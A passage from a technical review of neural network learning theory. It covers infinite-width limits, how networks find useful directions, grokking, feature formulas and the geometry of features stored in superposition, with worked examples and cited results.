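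The width experiments mostly support the hypothesis. *Tensor Programs V* trained four-layer transformers with widths from 256 to 32,768 and found that wider ones did at least as well almost throughout training. In Vyas and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet and Wikitext-103, the loss approached a finite limit as width grew, and its distance from that limit shrank as a power of width.

They also found an exception, in which some groups of narrow networks outperformed groups of wider ones when trained repeatedly on small images, half of which had wrong labels. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because it is a special case and stopping training earlier might well bring the same benefit.

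It is less clear which infinitely wide network real networks approximate. The theory behind µP assumes a fixed number of training steps, but developers usually train larger models for longer. At constant depth, the number of weights grows roughly as the square of the width, so if the number of tokens per weight and the batch size stay the same, a model 16 times wider trains for about 256 times as many steps. Differences between widths also grow during training, so wider models may not get closer to the theory's limit.

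Vyas and colleagues restrict their conclusions to a fixed training time for this reason. Late in training, the gap between finite and infinite networks also shrank with width n at a rate that depended on the task, whereas the standard correction to the infinite-width theory predicts 1/n for every task. Simon and colleagues expect theorists to need limits in which width and data grow together. To test such a limit's predictions about features, researchers would have to compare the representation kernels of models whose training length grows with their size, because they can't tell from the learning rate alone whether the models have learned the same things.

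## What do solvable models with nonlinear units predict?

Deep linear networks and lazy networks both handle nonlinear structure badly. A deep linear network can't learn the product of two independent inputs, because the product is uncorrelated with either input. A lazy network can learn it, but its kernel doesn't depend on the labels. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 possible pairs, and the kernel of a fully connected network weights all of them equally, so the network needs thousands of examples to fit the product of one pair. Models with nonlinear units and simplified data predict which directions a network learns, in what order, and how much data it needs.

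### One useful direction among many

Suppose each input x consists of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the correct output is g(u · x), where u is an unknown vector of length 1. Theorists call this a single-index model, or a multi-index model if the output depends on several directions. If a neuron's weight vector w also has length 1 and starts in a random direction, its initial overlap with u, m = w · u, is only about 1/√d.

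How fast the overlap grows depends on the first informative term of g. The Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on are uncorrelated with one another when z is Gaussian, and g can be written as a constant plus a weighted sum of them. If the lowest degree in this sum is k, and the neuron's own function φ contains that degree too, the neuron's output correlates with the correct answer in proportion to m^k while m is small. Gradient flow that keeps w at length 1 then gives, in suitable units of time,

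dm/dt = k m^(k−1) (1 − m²)

For k = 1 the overlap grows steadily from the start. For k = 2 it grows exponentially, like a mode in a deep linear network, and for larger k it hardly moves at first. The table gives the time the overlap takes to grow from 1/√d to 0.5.

| First informative degree k | Time, d = 100 | Time, d = 10,000 | Examples needed, each used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.54 | about d |
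| 2 | 0.87 | 2.03 | about d log d |
| 3 | 2.8 | 33 | about d² |
| 4 | 12.4 | 1,251 | about d³ |

The last column follows from the noise in single examples. A step of size η adds random movement in all d directions, which reduces the overlap by about η²dm once w is scaled back to length 1. The signal increases the overlap by about ηm^(k−1), which exceeds this reduction at m = 1/√d only if η is below about d^(−k/2). For k of at least 3, the training time is about d^((k−2)/2), and dividing it by the largest allowed η gives about d^(k−1) steps.

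A complicated function can therefore be easy to learn. The cube z³ is correlated with z, so it has k = 1, whereas z³ − 3z has k = 3. Once the neuron has found u, only a function of one variable is left to fit. A fixed kernel that treats all directions alike needs about d³ examples to fit the cubic part of either function. For z³ with d = 100, that means on the order of a million examples instead of a few hundred.

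These limits apply to plain gradient descent on fresh examples. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* that training with several passes over the same data can overcome them, because each pass in effect transforms the labels the network is fitting.

### Learning a staircase

When the output depends on several directions, learning one can make the next easier to learn. Suppose the inputs are 1 or −1 and the target is y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Early in training, the first term changes a neuron's weight on x₁ at a constant rate. The second term changes the weight on x₂ at a rate proportional to w₁, and the third changes the weight on x₃ at a rate proportional to w₁w₂. The network therefore learns the dependence on x₁ first, then x₂, then x₃. If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, each weight changes at a rate proportional to the product of the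 other two, and learning is about as slow as for k = 3.

The leap of a function is the largest number of new inputs that the network must pick up at once. The full staircase has a leap of one, while x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of two because it lacks the middle step, x₁x₂.

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared fully connected networks with their own neural tangent kernels on staircase and multi-index functions. The networks' errors were orders of magnitude lower than the kernels' above about 1,000 training examples. But for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the kernel did about as well as the network until about 10,000 examples. Natural images evidently contain much structure that a fixed kernel can use, so the gap on staircase and multi-index functions overstates what feature learning adds on small image datasets.

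### Why averaging over neurons is not enough

*A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory that correctly predicts when feature learning starts but is wrong about its benefit. The theory describes two-layer networks of finite width, trained with weight decay and added noise, using a mean-field approximation with one distribution of weights for all neurons. On sparse parity, where the answer is the product of a few of the inputs, it predicts that the weights favour no direction until the number of examples passes a critical value, when they turn abruptly towards the relevant inputs.

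The trained networks showed such a threshold, roughly where the theory predicted it, but their error then fell much faster than predicted. Göring and colleagues attribute the difference to a feedback loop. A neuron that starts out better aligned by chance receives larger updates, which align it further. As it improves the network's output, less error remains for the other neurons to learn from, and weight decay dominates their updates. As a result, a few neurons specialize while most stay near their initial state.

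Göring and colleagues corrected the theory with a small change, giving each input its own adjustable variance in the distribution of weights. This variance can grow for relevant inputs and shrink for irrelevant ones. The revised theory matched the networks' learning curves quantitatively. It also removed a penalty proportional to the number of inputs, which arose in the plain version because it had no way to exclude any of them.

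*Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2026) estimates how much data a network needs without solving equations of this kind. The number of examples needed is proportional to minus the logarithm of the probability that a network with random weights already computes something close to the target. The paper then compares ways a layer could make a good fit more probable, such as stretching all its neurons slightly along a useful feature or letting a few neurons specialize, and selects the one that needs the least data. This method shows how the amount of data scales with width and input dimension, but it doesn't give exact numbers.

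### Why networks add with waves

In modular addition, a network has to add two whole numbers a and b modulo p. Trained networks represent these numbers as sine and cosine waves, as in Lin's experiments with the neural tangent kernel. Trigonometry shows why waves are useful. A unit that squares its input can compute

(cos(ωa + s) + cos(ωb + t))²,  ω = 2πk/p

for some whole number k, and the expansion of this square contains cos(ω(a + b) + s + t). Let the unit's output weight for a candidate answer c be cos(ωc + s + t). In the average over units with different phases s and t, everything cancels except a term proportional to cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

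Many other solutions fit the same data, so this doesn't explain why training finds waves. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) derived the waves from the maximization of the margin at the end of training, where the margin is the amount by which the correct answer's score exceeds that of the best wrong answer. They proved, for simplified networks, that maximizing the margin completely determines the features, and that for modular addition these features are waves. The result closely matches what interpretability researchers had found by examining the internals of trained networks. It doesn't predict the order in which a network learns the frequencies, because it concerns only the final state.

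*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti et al., 2025) derives the order from the training dynamics. When a two-layer network starts from very small weights, its neurons are dormant, meaning they hardly affect the output. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction in which its output correlates best with the remaining error, and grows faster the stronger this correlation. The first neuron to reach a noticeable size becomes active. The active neurons then reduce the loss together, which changes the remaining error, and the neurons that are still dormant repeat the process. For linear networks, this procedure recovers the known result that modes are learned from strongest to weakest.

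For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues encoded each number a as a fixed pattern of p values shifted by a places. They proved that, for units that square their input, the best direction for a dormant neuron is always a wave at the pattern's strongest frequency. The correlation grows as the cube of that frequency's strength, so a frequency half as strong takes about eight times as long to emerge, other things being equal. After one group of neurons has learned the strongest frequency, the remaining problem has the same form with that frequency removed.

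They tested this with p = 20, 18 hidden units and a pattern made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves from strongest to weakest, and the theory closely approximated the timing. According to the formula, the loss should fall from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and finally to zero. The units also split into groups by frequency, with different phases within each group.

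Training included all 400 pairs of numbers, so the experiment doesn't test how the network generalizes. Under the more common encoding, which gives each number its own input, all frequencies are equally strong and the theory predicts no particular order for learning them. Kunin and colleagues cite other work that found similar waves in large pretrained language models doing arithmetic, but the theorem covers only small networks with squaring units.

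### Grokking

In grokking, a network that trains on only some of the pairs fits those pairs perfectly long before its accuracy on the rest rises. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) explains this delay as a change of regime. The network first fits the training examples with its initial features, much as kernel regression would. It learns better features only later, when the training loss is already low.

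In their account, a long delay requires three things. The main eigenvectors of the initial neural tangent kernel must match the labels poorly, so that the first solution generalizes badly. The dataset must be large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but not so large that test and training loss fall together. And training must start in the lazy regime, since otherwise the network would learn good features straight away.

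This can be tested by making training rich from the start. *Position* (2025) lists several ways to do so, including smaller initial weights, a smaller output multiplier and larger target values. It reports that Kumar and colleagues found that such changes removed the delay in various settings. Their evidence includes artificial tasks, handwritten digits from MNIST and one-layer transformers. Grokking on MNIST shows that the mechanism can operate on real images, but doesn't show that it normally does.

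Weight decay can drive the second phase. In a linear network with one hidden unit and output ab, gradient flow without weight decay conserves a² − b². With weight decay of strength λ, this difference shrinks as e^(−2λt). If the network starts at a = 4 and b = 0, the correct output is 1 and λ = 0.001, it fits the target in a fraction of a time unit, but the difference takes about 350 time units to halve. During this second phase, the weights drift through solutions that all fit the training data almost equally well. This network is too small for the drift to change its answers, but in a larger one, solutions that agree on the training data can differ on new inputs. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses this sequence formally, as fast convergence to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift towards the rich one.

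Researchers still disagree about what causes grokking. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that the size of the weights is correlated with grokking, but that it's unclear whether one causes the other. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) compare solutions by how quickly the volume of nearby weights with almost minimal loss shrinks as the loss limit tightens. In networks with squaring units, this volume shrinks more slowly around generalizing solutions than around memorizing ones, so statistical theory favours the generalizing ones when both fit the data. This is compatible with a shift from lazy to rich training, but it explains only which solution is preferred. Cullen and colleagues rely on measurements during training to determine when the network reaches it.

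### The neural feature ansatz

The models so far start from a known target. The neural feature ansatz, by contrast, is a formula for trained networks in general. It relates the first layer's weights W to how sensitive the output f is to each direction of the input:

WᵀW ∝ Gˢ,  G = average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ over the training inputs

Here ∇f is the gradient with respect to the input, not the weights, and s is a positive exponent. WᵀW shows which input directions the layer amplifies. If f = 3x₁ + x₂, for example, the gradient is (3, 1) everywhere, so the ansatz implies that the layer amplifies only the direction (3, 1) and ignores any other inputs.

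The formula is exact in an aligned deep linear network. If L layers share a mode of strength a equally, each has strength a^(1/L), so the mode's entry in WᵀW is a^(2/L) and its entry in G is a², which gives an exponent of 1/L. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves this for gradient flow from balanced initial weights and shows that, with weight decay, the relation also emerges from unbalanced ones. It also constructs nonlinear networks that fit their training data arbitrarily well but violate the ansatz.

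The formula nevertheless works well on real data. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) introduced it and found correlations of 0.970 to 0.998 between the first layer's WᵀW and G on four tasks that involved classifying photographs of faces. Beaglehole and Mitliagkas (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, attribute the match to gradient descent, whose updates align the weights with the gradients at each layer.

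The ansatz also provides a way to learn features without a neural network. A recursive feature machine fits a kernel model, computes G from it, uses G to reweight the inputs and repeats. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports that these machines also grok modular arithmetic. Delayed generalization therefore doesn't require hidden neurons or gradient descent on their weights, although these machines, like networks, must learn features before they generalize.

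### A theorem to replace it

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived an alternative that has to hold once training with weight decay has converged. Let h be the input to a layer with weights W, ℓᵢ the loss on example i, n the number of examples and λ the strength of weight decay. At convergence the gradient of the total loss is zero:

λW + (1/n) Σᵢ (∂ℓᵢ/∂(Wh)) hᵢᵀ = 0

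Multiplying by Wᵀ and applying the chain rule gives

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ (∇ₕℓᵢ) hᵢᵀ

The proof is only a few lines long and applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, and the result has no exponent to tune. Weight decay shrinks the weights, so a direction remains in them only if the training examples keep reinforcing it.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues checked the equation on five-layer ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At the end of training, its two sides were generally more strongly correlated than those of the ansatz. When they used the equation in a recursive feature machine, average accuracy over 120 tabular datasets was 85.2%, against 85.1% with the ansatz and 83.7% for a kernel without feature learning. The two formulas are therefore nearly interchangeable in practice on such data. For a common class of kernels, both formulas sum over pairs of examples and differ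 only in how they weight similar pairs. In modular arithmetic, the two sets of weights were almost proportional.

The formulas give different predictions when the inputs that usually affect the output are not the ones that need large weights. Boix-Adsera and colleagues built such a case with the target 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. The input is almost always (1, 1, 0, 0) and takes other values only once in 100,000 examples. At the common input, the output is sensitive to x₁ and x₂ but not to x₃ or x₄, so x₁ and x₂ account for almost all of G. But the network needs much larger weights to fit x₃x₄, whose coefficient is 50 times as large. The trained weights had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the theorem's formula and less than 0.068 with the ansatz.

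Neither formula can make predictions from the data alone, since both contain gradients of the trained network. The theorem is also of little use for tracking training. On CIFAR-10, its two sides were only weakly correlated for most of training, and the correlation rose sharply near the end.

### Data with a hierarchy

None of these models explains why networks benefit from many layers. One possible reason is that real data are hierarchical, as when letters form words and words form sentences. In a random hierarchy model, the label is a single symbol. A random rule replaces it with s symbols, each of which is replaced in the same way, for L levels in total. Each symbol has m possible replacements, and the network receives only the final s^L symbols as input.

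Different rewritings of the same hidden symbol are synonyms, and they have the same statistical relation to the label. A layer can therefore group them without seeing the hidden symbol, and the next layer has the same task with one level fewer. Earlier work had conjectured that a deep network needs on the order of m^L examples and a shallow one m^(s^L). With s = 2, m = 4 and L = 3, these are 64 and 65,536 examples. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proved the claim about deep networks for a convolutional network trained one layer at a time. Its architecture matches the tree, so it doesn't have to learn how the tree groups the symbols. The claim about shallow networks remains a conjecture.

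Dandi and colleagues developed a theory that doesn't need to know the hierarchy in advance. They also train layer by layer, from very small weights. Let z be the representation entering a layer and w the weights of one of its neurons. While the network's output is still close to zero, the error is approximately the label y, and the neuron changes at the rate

dw/dt ≈ c₀ · average(y z) + c₁ · average(y z zᵀ) w

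where c₀ and c₁ are constants that differ between neurons. The first term contains ordinary correlations. The second contains a matrix C = average(y z zᵀ), which multiplies w at every step and so amplifies the eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues, positive or negative.

For y = x₁x₂ with inputs of 1 and −1, C has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first gives the direction x₁ + x₂, from which two ReLU units can compute the product. For a product of three inputs, C is zero, so this theory can't be used to identify the relevant directions.

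Neural Low-Degree Filtering turns the approximation into an algorithm. At each layer it keeps the leading eigenvectors of C, passes them through random nonlinear units and repeats the calculation on the result. It selects features that are simple in the current representation and predict the label. A feature becomes detectable when its correlation with the label exceeds the noise from a finite number of examples, so halving the correlation roughly quadruples the data required.

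In one solvable example, a few hidden variables are quadratic functions of the d inputs, and the output is a quadratic function of those variables. The output therefore has degree four in the inputs, and a fixed kernel needs about d⁴ examples to learn it. The layerwise method needs slightly more than d² because it solves two quadratic problems in turn. With √d hidden variables, the predicted number is d^2.5. For d = 100, that is on the order of 100,000 examples, compared with 100 million for the kernel. In simulations with d from 80 to 140, the error fell near the predicted sample size, as the hidden variables became detectable.

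Dandi and colleagues also tested the method on CIFAR-10, with the classes merged into animals and vehicles. It did better than random features, and it matched or beat gradient descent when data were scarce or training had just begun. The first convolutional layer produced colour and edge detectors similar to those in trained networks. When gradient descent trained a network one layer at a time, each layer moved towards the predicted features while it was being trained, but these distinct steps disappeared when all layers trained together.

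In their most precise test, they predicted how many images it would take for each feature to emerge. The features emerged near the predicted numbers, but in the filtering algorithm rather than in a network trained by gradient descent. Stopping at pairwise products seems reasonable for this dataset, because Dandi and colleagues showed in a talk on the work that the label correlates steadily less with terms of higher degree, both in the pixels and in each later representation.

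### More feature learning, no better generalization

Most theories of feature learning include a measure of how much the representations change, but this may not measure how good they become. Göring, London and colleagues tested three kinds of measure on networks trained with true and with shuffled labels: the change in the neural tangent kernel, how few directions of the last layer the output uses, and how features share a layer's dimensions. On CIFAR-10, neither of the first two distinguished networks trained with true labels from those trained with shuffled ones, which agrees with what Nam and colleagues found for the last layer.

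On staircase functions, the neural tangent kernel at first seemed more informative, because with about 3,000 examples or more it changed more under true labels than under shuffled ones. But this difference vanished when Göring and colleagues rescaled the network's output, which hardly changed the test error. The third measure was not very informative for the final layer, even with 20,000 examples, when the test loss was 0.0000002 with true labels and 6.4 with shuffled ones.

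A network can also generalize well with little feature learning if its initial kernel already suits the task. To predict generalization, a theory therefore has to specify which features the network learns and how they relate to the target, as the models of single directions, staircases and modular addition do.

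## How many features can a layer store, and how are they arranged?

A layer can store many more features than it has dimensions if few of them are active at once and a nonlinear function reads them out. Elhage and colleagues showed this in 2022 with the toy model of superposition, a network small enough to analyse and whose features are known in advance. The number of features that fit depends on how the network reads them out, and computing new features takes far more neurons than storing them.

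### A network that reproduces its input

The input x is a list of n features. Each one is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. The network compresses x into a hidden vector of m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that carries feature i, and b is a list of adjustable constants, the biases. Training minimizes the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. (From here on, n counts features and m is the width.)

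Training only has to determine which features the network stores and in which directions. The network's output depends on W only through WᵀW, the matrix of inner products between the feature directions. The diagonal entries show how strongly the network stores each feature, and the other entries show how much one feature interferes with reading another. Like the representation kernel, WᵀW does not determine which hidden unit responds to which feature.

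Without the ReLU, sharing dimensions would bring no benefit. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, shows that if the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, any linear reconstruction from m numbers has an error of at least n − m times the variance of one feature. This holds even if the readout uses a different matrix from W. A network can reach this minimum by storing m features perfectly and predicting the average value of the others. If some features matter more, the best linear network keeps the m most important ones, however sparse they are.

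A ReLU changes this because it replaces negative numbers with zero. When a feature is inactive, its correct output is zero, so interference that pushes the output below zero causes no error. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference, but it lowers the outputs of active features too.

### Two features in one dimension

Suppose a network has to store two equally important features in one hidden number. It can store them in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1), so that h = x₁ − x₂ and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only one feature is active, the network reproduces both values exactly. If both are active, the output for the larger feature is the difference between the two values and the other output is zero, so each output is too low by the smaller value. For two random values between 0 and 1, the square of the smaller one averages 1/6, so the two squared errors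 add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/3.

Alternatively, the network can store one feature perfectly and always output the other's mean, p/2. The loss is then the variance of the feature it dropped, p/3 − p²/4.

| Probability p that a feature is active | Loss, opposite directions | Loss, one feature kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |
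| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active (probability p), but sharing a dimension causes one only when both features are active (probability p²). For rare features, p² is much smaller than p, so sharing causes much less error. The better strategy switches abruptly from sharing to dropping as p rises past 4/7. Elhage and colleagues found a similarly abrupt change when they trained such networks with varying feature sparsity and importance.

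The table compares only two arrangements. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath solved the case without biases exactly and found a third arrangement when both features are common and important. Both features' directions then point the same way with length 1/√2, and the network outputs the average of the two values for each feature. The loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for keeping one feature and predicting the other's mean, so the crossing point doesn't move. McGrath also found that the best weights can differ somewhat from the idealized ones and sometimes change gradually with sparsity, which blurs part of the boundary.

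### Pairs, polygons and polytopes

When a network has more features to store, they can share dimensions in more ways. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network five dimensions for 20 features of decreasing importance. When all the features were always active, the network stored the five most important and left out the rest, as a linear network would. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, at first by pairing the less important ones in opposite directions.

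When all features are equally common and important, they settle into regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues describe these with a measure of how much of a dimension each feature gets, which they call feature dimensionality and others call capacity:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature that is perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. In an opposite pair, each feature has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The capacities of all features can't add up to more than the width m.

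| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Overlap with each other direction | Capacity per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.33 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 (two), −0.81 (two) | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | some positive, some negative | 3/8 |

In the first three shapes, all the overlaps are negative, so the ReLU removes all interference when only one feature is active. But in the triangle, if all three features are active at the same strength, their directions cancel and h is zero. h is also zero when no features are active, so no readout can tell the two inputs apart.

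In a pentagon, neighbouring directions have positive overlaps, which the network can only suppress with a bias. If the squared length of each direction is 1.447 and the bias is −0.447, a single active feature with the value 1 produces the correct output of 1, and its neighbours' outputs are exactly zero. But a feature with the value 0.5 comes out as 0.28, and one below about 0.31 comes out as zero. Trained networks use a smaller bias, which lets some interference through but distorts the active features less.

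Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The average number of dimensions per stored feature stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, instead of changing smoothly, because the networks kept storing features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Geometry probably explains the pairs, since at most 2m directions fit into m dimensions without any two overlapping positively, and m perpendicular pairs reach that limit.

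The larger networks also arranged features in small shapes in perpendicular subspaces, so features in different shapes don't interfere with one another. Five features in three dimensions, for example, tend to form a triangle and a separate pair. Each feature in the triangle has a capacity of 2/3 and each feature in the pair has 1/2, instead of all five having 3/5.

The shapes distort when some features occur more often than others. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of a pentagon more common, the other features moved away from it. When the researchers made it rare enough, the network stopped storing that feature and the other four formed two opposite pairs. Correlations between features also change the arrangement.

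Changes during training can be just as abrupt. In a network whose features all ended up in opposite pairs, individual features' capacities jumped between values, and the loss dropped at the same moments. All the features were equally common and important, so the differences in strength that produce steps in deep linear networks can't explain these jumps. McGrath's calculation suggests another cause. For some levels of sparsity and importance, the loss has two minima, and a network could move from one to the other. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many small jumps like these, but they didn't test this.

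The exact shapes may well be specific to this model, and Elhage and colleagues themselves think there is a good chance that they are. Researchers at Redwood Research found that the boundaries between strategies look quite different with other activation functions. According to Shi and colleagues, the ReLU model forms many small shapes, while a related model with a quadratic objective, from *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), favours one large group of overlapping features.

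In that model, features share dimensions only if their kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a Gaussian. Kurtosis measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. A feature that is either on or off has a kurtosis above 3 if it is on for less than about 21% or more than about 79% of inputs.

Superposition depends on the angles between feature directions, so a neuron that responds to several unrelated features does not prove it. A rotation can mix perpendicular features across neurons without causing any interference. Shi and colleagues also cite evidence that random initial weights can cause one neuron to respond to several features even when the layer has room for all of them.

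### From partial to full representation

When a layer has thousands of features, listing their shapes is impractical, but averages over many features become predictable. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) developed a theory of the same toy model at this scale in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*. In their setup, all features are equally important, active features take values between 0 and 2, and on average E of the n features are active at once.

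Guo and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average, and varied the width. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, although nothing distinguished the features in advance. The directions in one group had a length of about 1, while those in the other had shrunk almost to zero. The first group grew with the width until, at a critical width, it included every feature. They call this a transition from partial to full representation.

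Superposition occurs on both sides of the transition, because the networks always store more than m features. The two-feature calculation explains why. A network with m perpendicular features can add one more opposite an existing one. The benefit is proportional to E/n, the probability that the new feature is active, and the harm is proportional to (E/n)², so the benefit exceeds the harm whenever features are rare.

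To calculate where the transition happens, Guo and colleagues assume that r features have directions of equal length and the other n − r have none. Interference then depends on how much the r directions overlap. Their inner products form a table with r ones on the diagonal, if the directions have length 1, and a rank of at most m. The squares of the entries in such a table always add up to at least r²/m. Subtracting the diagonal and averaging over the remaining entries gives the Welch bound:

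average squared overlap ≥ (r − m) / (m(r − 1))

Every shape in the table above reaches this minimum, so the bound doesn't determine which shape a network will learn. When r is much larger than m, the minimum is close to 1/m, the average for random directions, so careful arrangement hardly reduces the average squared overlap.

The theory treats the total interference on a feature, or crosstalk, as Gaussian noise with the smallest variance the bound allows. In a full representation, this variance is about 4E/(3m), where 4/3 is the average squared value of an active feature. With E = 50 active features and a width of m = 1,000, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.26, while an active feature has an average value of 1.

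The noise affects all n features, but only E of them are active, so the bias has to cut off almost all of the noise. This requires a threshold of roughly √(2 ln(n/E)) standard deviations, which also shrinks the active features. As in the pentagon example, longer directions can make up for this shrinkage on average but not for every value. In a wide layer, the remaining error dominates the loss.

The average loss per feature is then approximately:

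- (4/3) · E/n for a feature that the network doesn't store, whatever the width
- (2/3) · E² log(n/E) / (mn) for a stored feature when the network stores all of them

The two costs are equal at a width of ½E log(n/E), but the transition comes at twice this width. Storing one more feature also adds crosstalk to all the others, so it has to bring a larger benefit than its own cost. The critical width is therefore about

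m* ≈ E log(n/E)

For 50 active features out of 10,000, the formula gives a critical width of 265. The predicted growth with E matched the trained networks, but the constant in front is less certain. The formula applies strictly only when E is large and n is much larger than E, and it doesn't correctly predict how the critical width depends on how much the values of active features vary.

Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from features that the network doesn't store, and the loss grows in proportion to E but hardly falls as the network gets wider. Well above the critical width, the loss comes from crosstalk, so doubling the width halves it, and raising E from 50 to 100 multiplies it by about 3.5. Experiments with 10,000 features confirmed both patterns. The loss of language models also falls roughly in inverse proportion to width, but this is indirect evidence for the theory.

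When some features are more common than others, the network stores the common ones first and gives them more space. This raises the critical width, because the rarest features are stored last, but lowers the loss. The simplest version of the theory doesn't predict the lower loss above the critical width, because it treats all stored directions alike. Guo and colleagues explained it for features whose frequencies differ slightly by letting each direction take up a different share of the space.

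The critical width also determines how many features fit into each dimension. If every feature is active with a fixed probability p, then E = pn, and a network can store about 1/(p log(1/p)) features per dimension without dropping any. This is about 22 for p = 0.01 and 145 for p = 0.001. Capacity is therefore proportional to width, and it grows exponentially with width only if the number of active features stays fixed as n grows.

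### Capacity depends on the readout

With unlimited precision, a single number could store arbitrarily many on-off features in its digits, so how many fit depends on how the network has to read them. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two on-off features stored in opposite directions. A ReLU readout recovers 89% of each feature's variance when each is on 10% of the time, and 99% when each is on 1% of the time. The best linear readout recovers 50%, however rare the features are. A linear probe, which is a linear readout that researchers fit to test for a feature, can therefore perform poorly on a feature that the next layer can read almost perfectly.

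The most powerful practical readout comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If at most k of the n features are active and W is a suitable matrix, such as a random one, a width of about k log(n/k) is enough to recover x exactly. The readout picks the input whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, among all inputs that would produce the observed h. The toy model can't do this search, since its readout is one matrix, a bias and a ReLU, but its critical width has the same form.

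A purely linear readout needs a much wider layer. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that a width of order k² log n is enough for one fixed linear map to recover each of n features to within an error ε, on every input with at most k active features. They also proved that almost as much width is necessary.

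The first half of the proof uses random directions. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features can't change any reading by more than ε, even if all their effects add up. Random directions for n features meet this condition at a width of about 4k² log(n)/ε². For a million features with ten active at once and an error ε of 0.5, the width is about 22,000.

Garg and colleagues showed that no other design does much better. They considered the matrix of overlaps between each feature's readout vector and every feature's direction. Its rank can't exceed the layer's width, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1. If the layer is too narrow, the other entries can't all be close to zero, and some readout vector must overlap noticeably with at least 2k other directions. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so an input that activates those k features makes the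 reading fail.

| Readout | What it has to achieve | Width, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the sparsest match | Exact recovery of every input with k active features | k log(n/k) |
| One linear map | Small error on every input with k active features | Between k² log(n/k)/log k and k² log n |
| ReLU with a bias, in the toy model | Low average error on random inputs with about k active features | k log(n/k) |

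Garg and colleagues also proved that their lower bound still holds when the readout has a bias and an activation function and only needs to determine whether each feature is on or off. This is consistent with the last row of the table because the two results concern different inputs. On a random input, the interference from k features mostly cancels and is typically about √(k/m). On the worst input, all the interference adds up, so it grows in proportion to k instead of √k. In the example with ten active features out of a million, typical interference at a width of 1,000 would be only about 0.1. A network trained on average error can therefore use a much narrower layer than the guarantee requires, but it will make large errors on a few combinations of features whose interference adds up.

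A feature's direction and the vector that reads it can be different. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1) read them perfectly, because each is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. Garg and colleagues constructed large sets of features whose directions all point almost the same way but which a linear map can still read accurately. If all the vectors must have a length close to 1 and the error must be very small, each reading vector has to nearly match its feature's direction, and unrelated features have to be nearly perpendicular. The toy model uses W for both storing and reading, so it can't read a feature with a vector that differs from the feature's direction.

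### Storing features and computing with them

The network so far has only had to reproduce its input, but a layer in a real network also has to combine features into new ones, such as a feature that is active only when two others are. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute the absolute value of each feature. If features don't share neurons, this takes two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When the features were sparse enough, a network with 100 features and only 40 neurons learned to compute approximate absolute values using shared neurons. Some neurons cancelled the interference that others caused.

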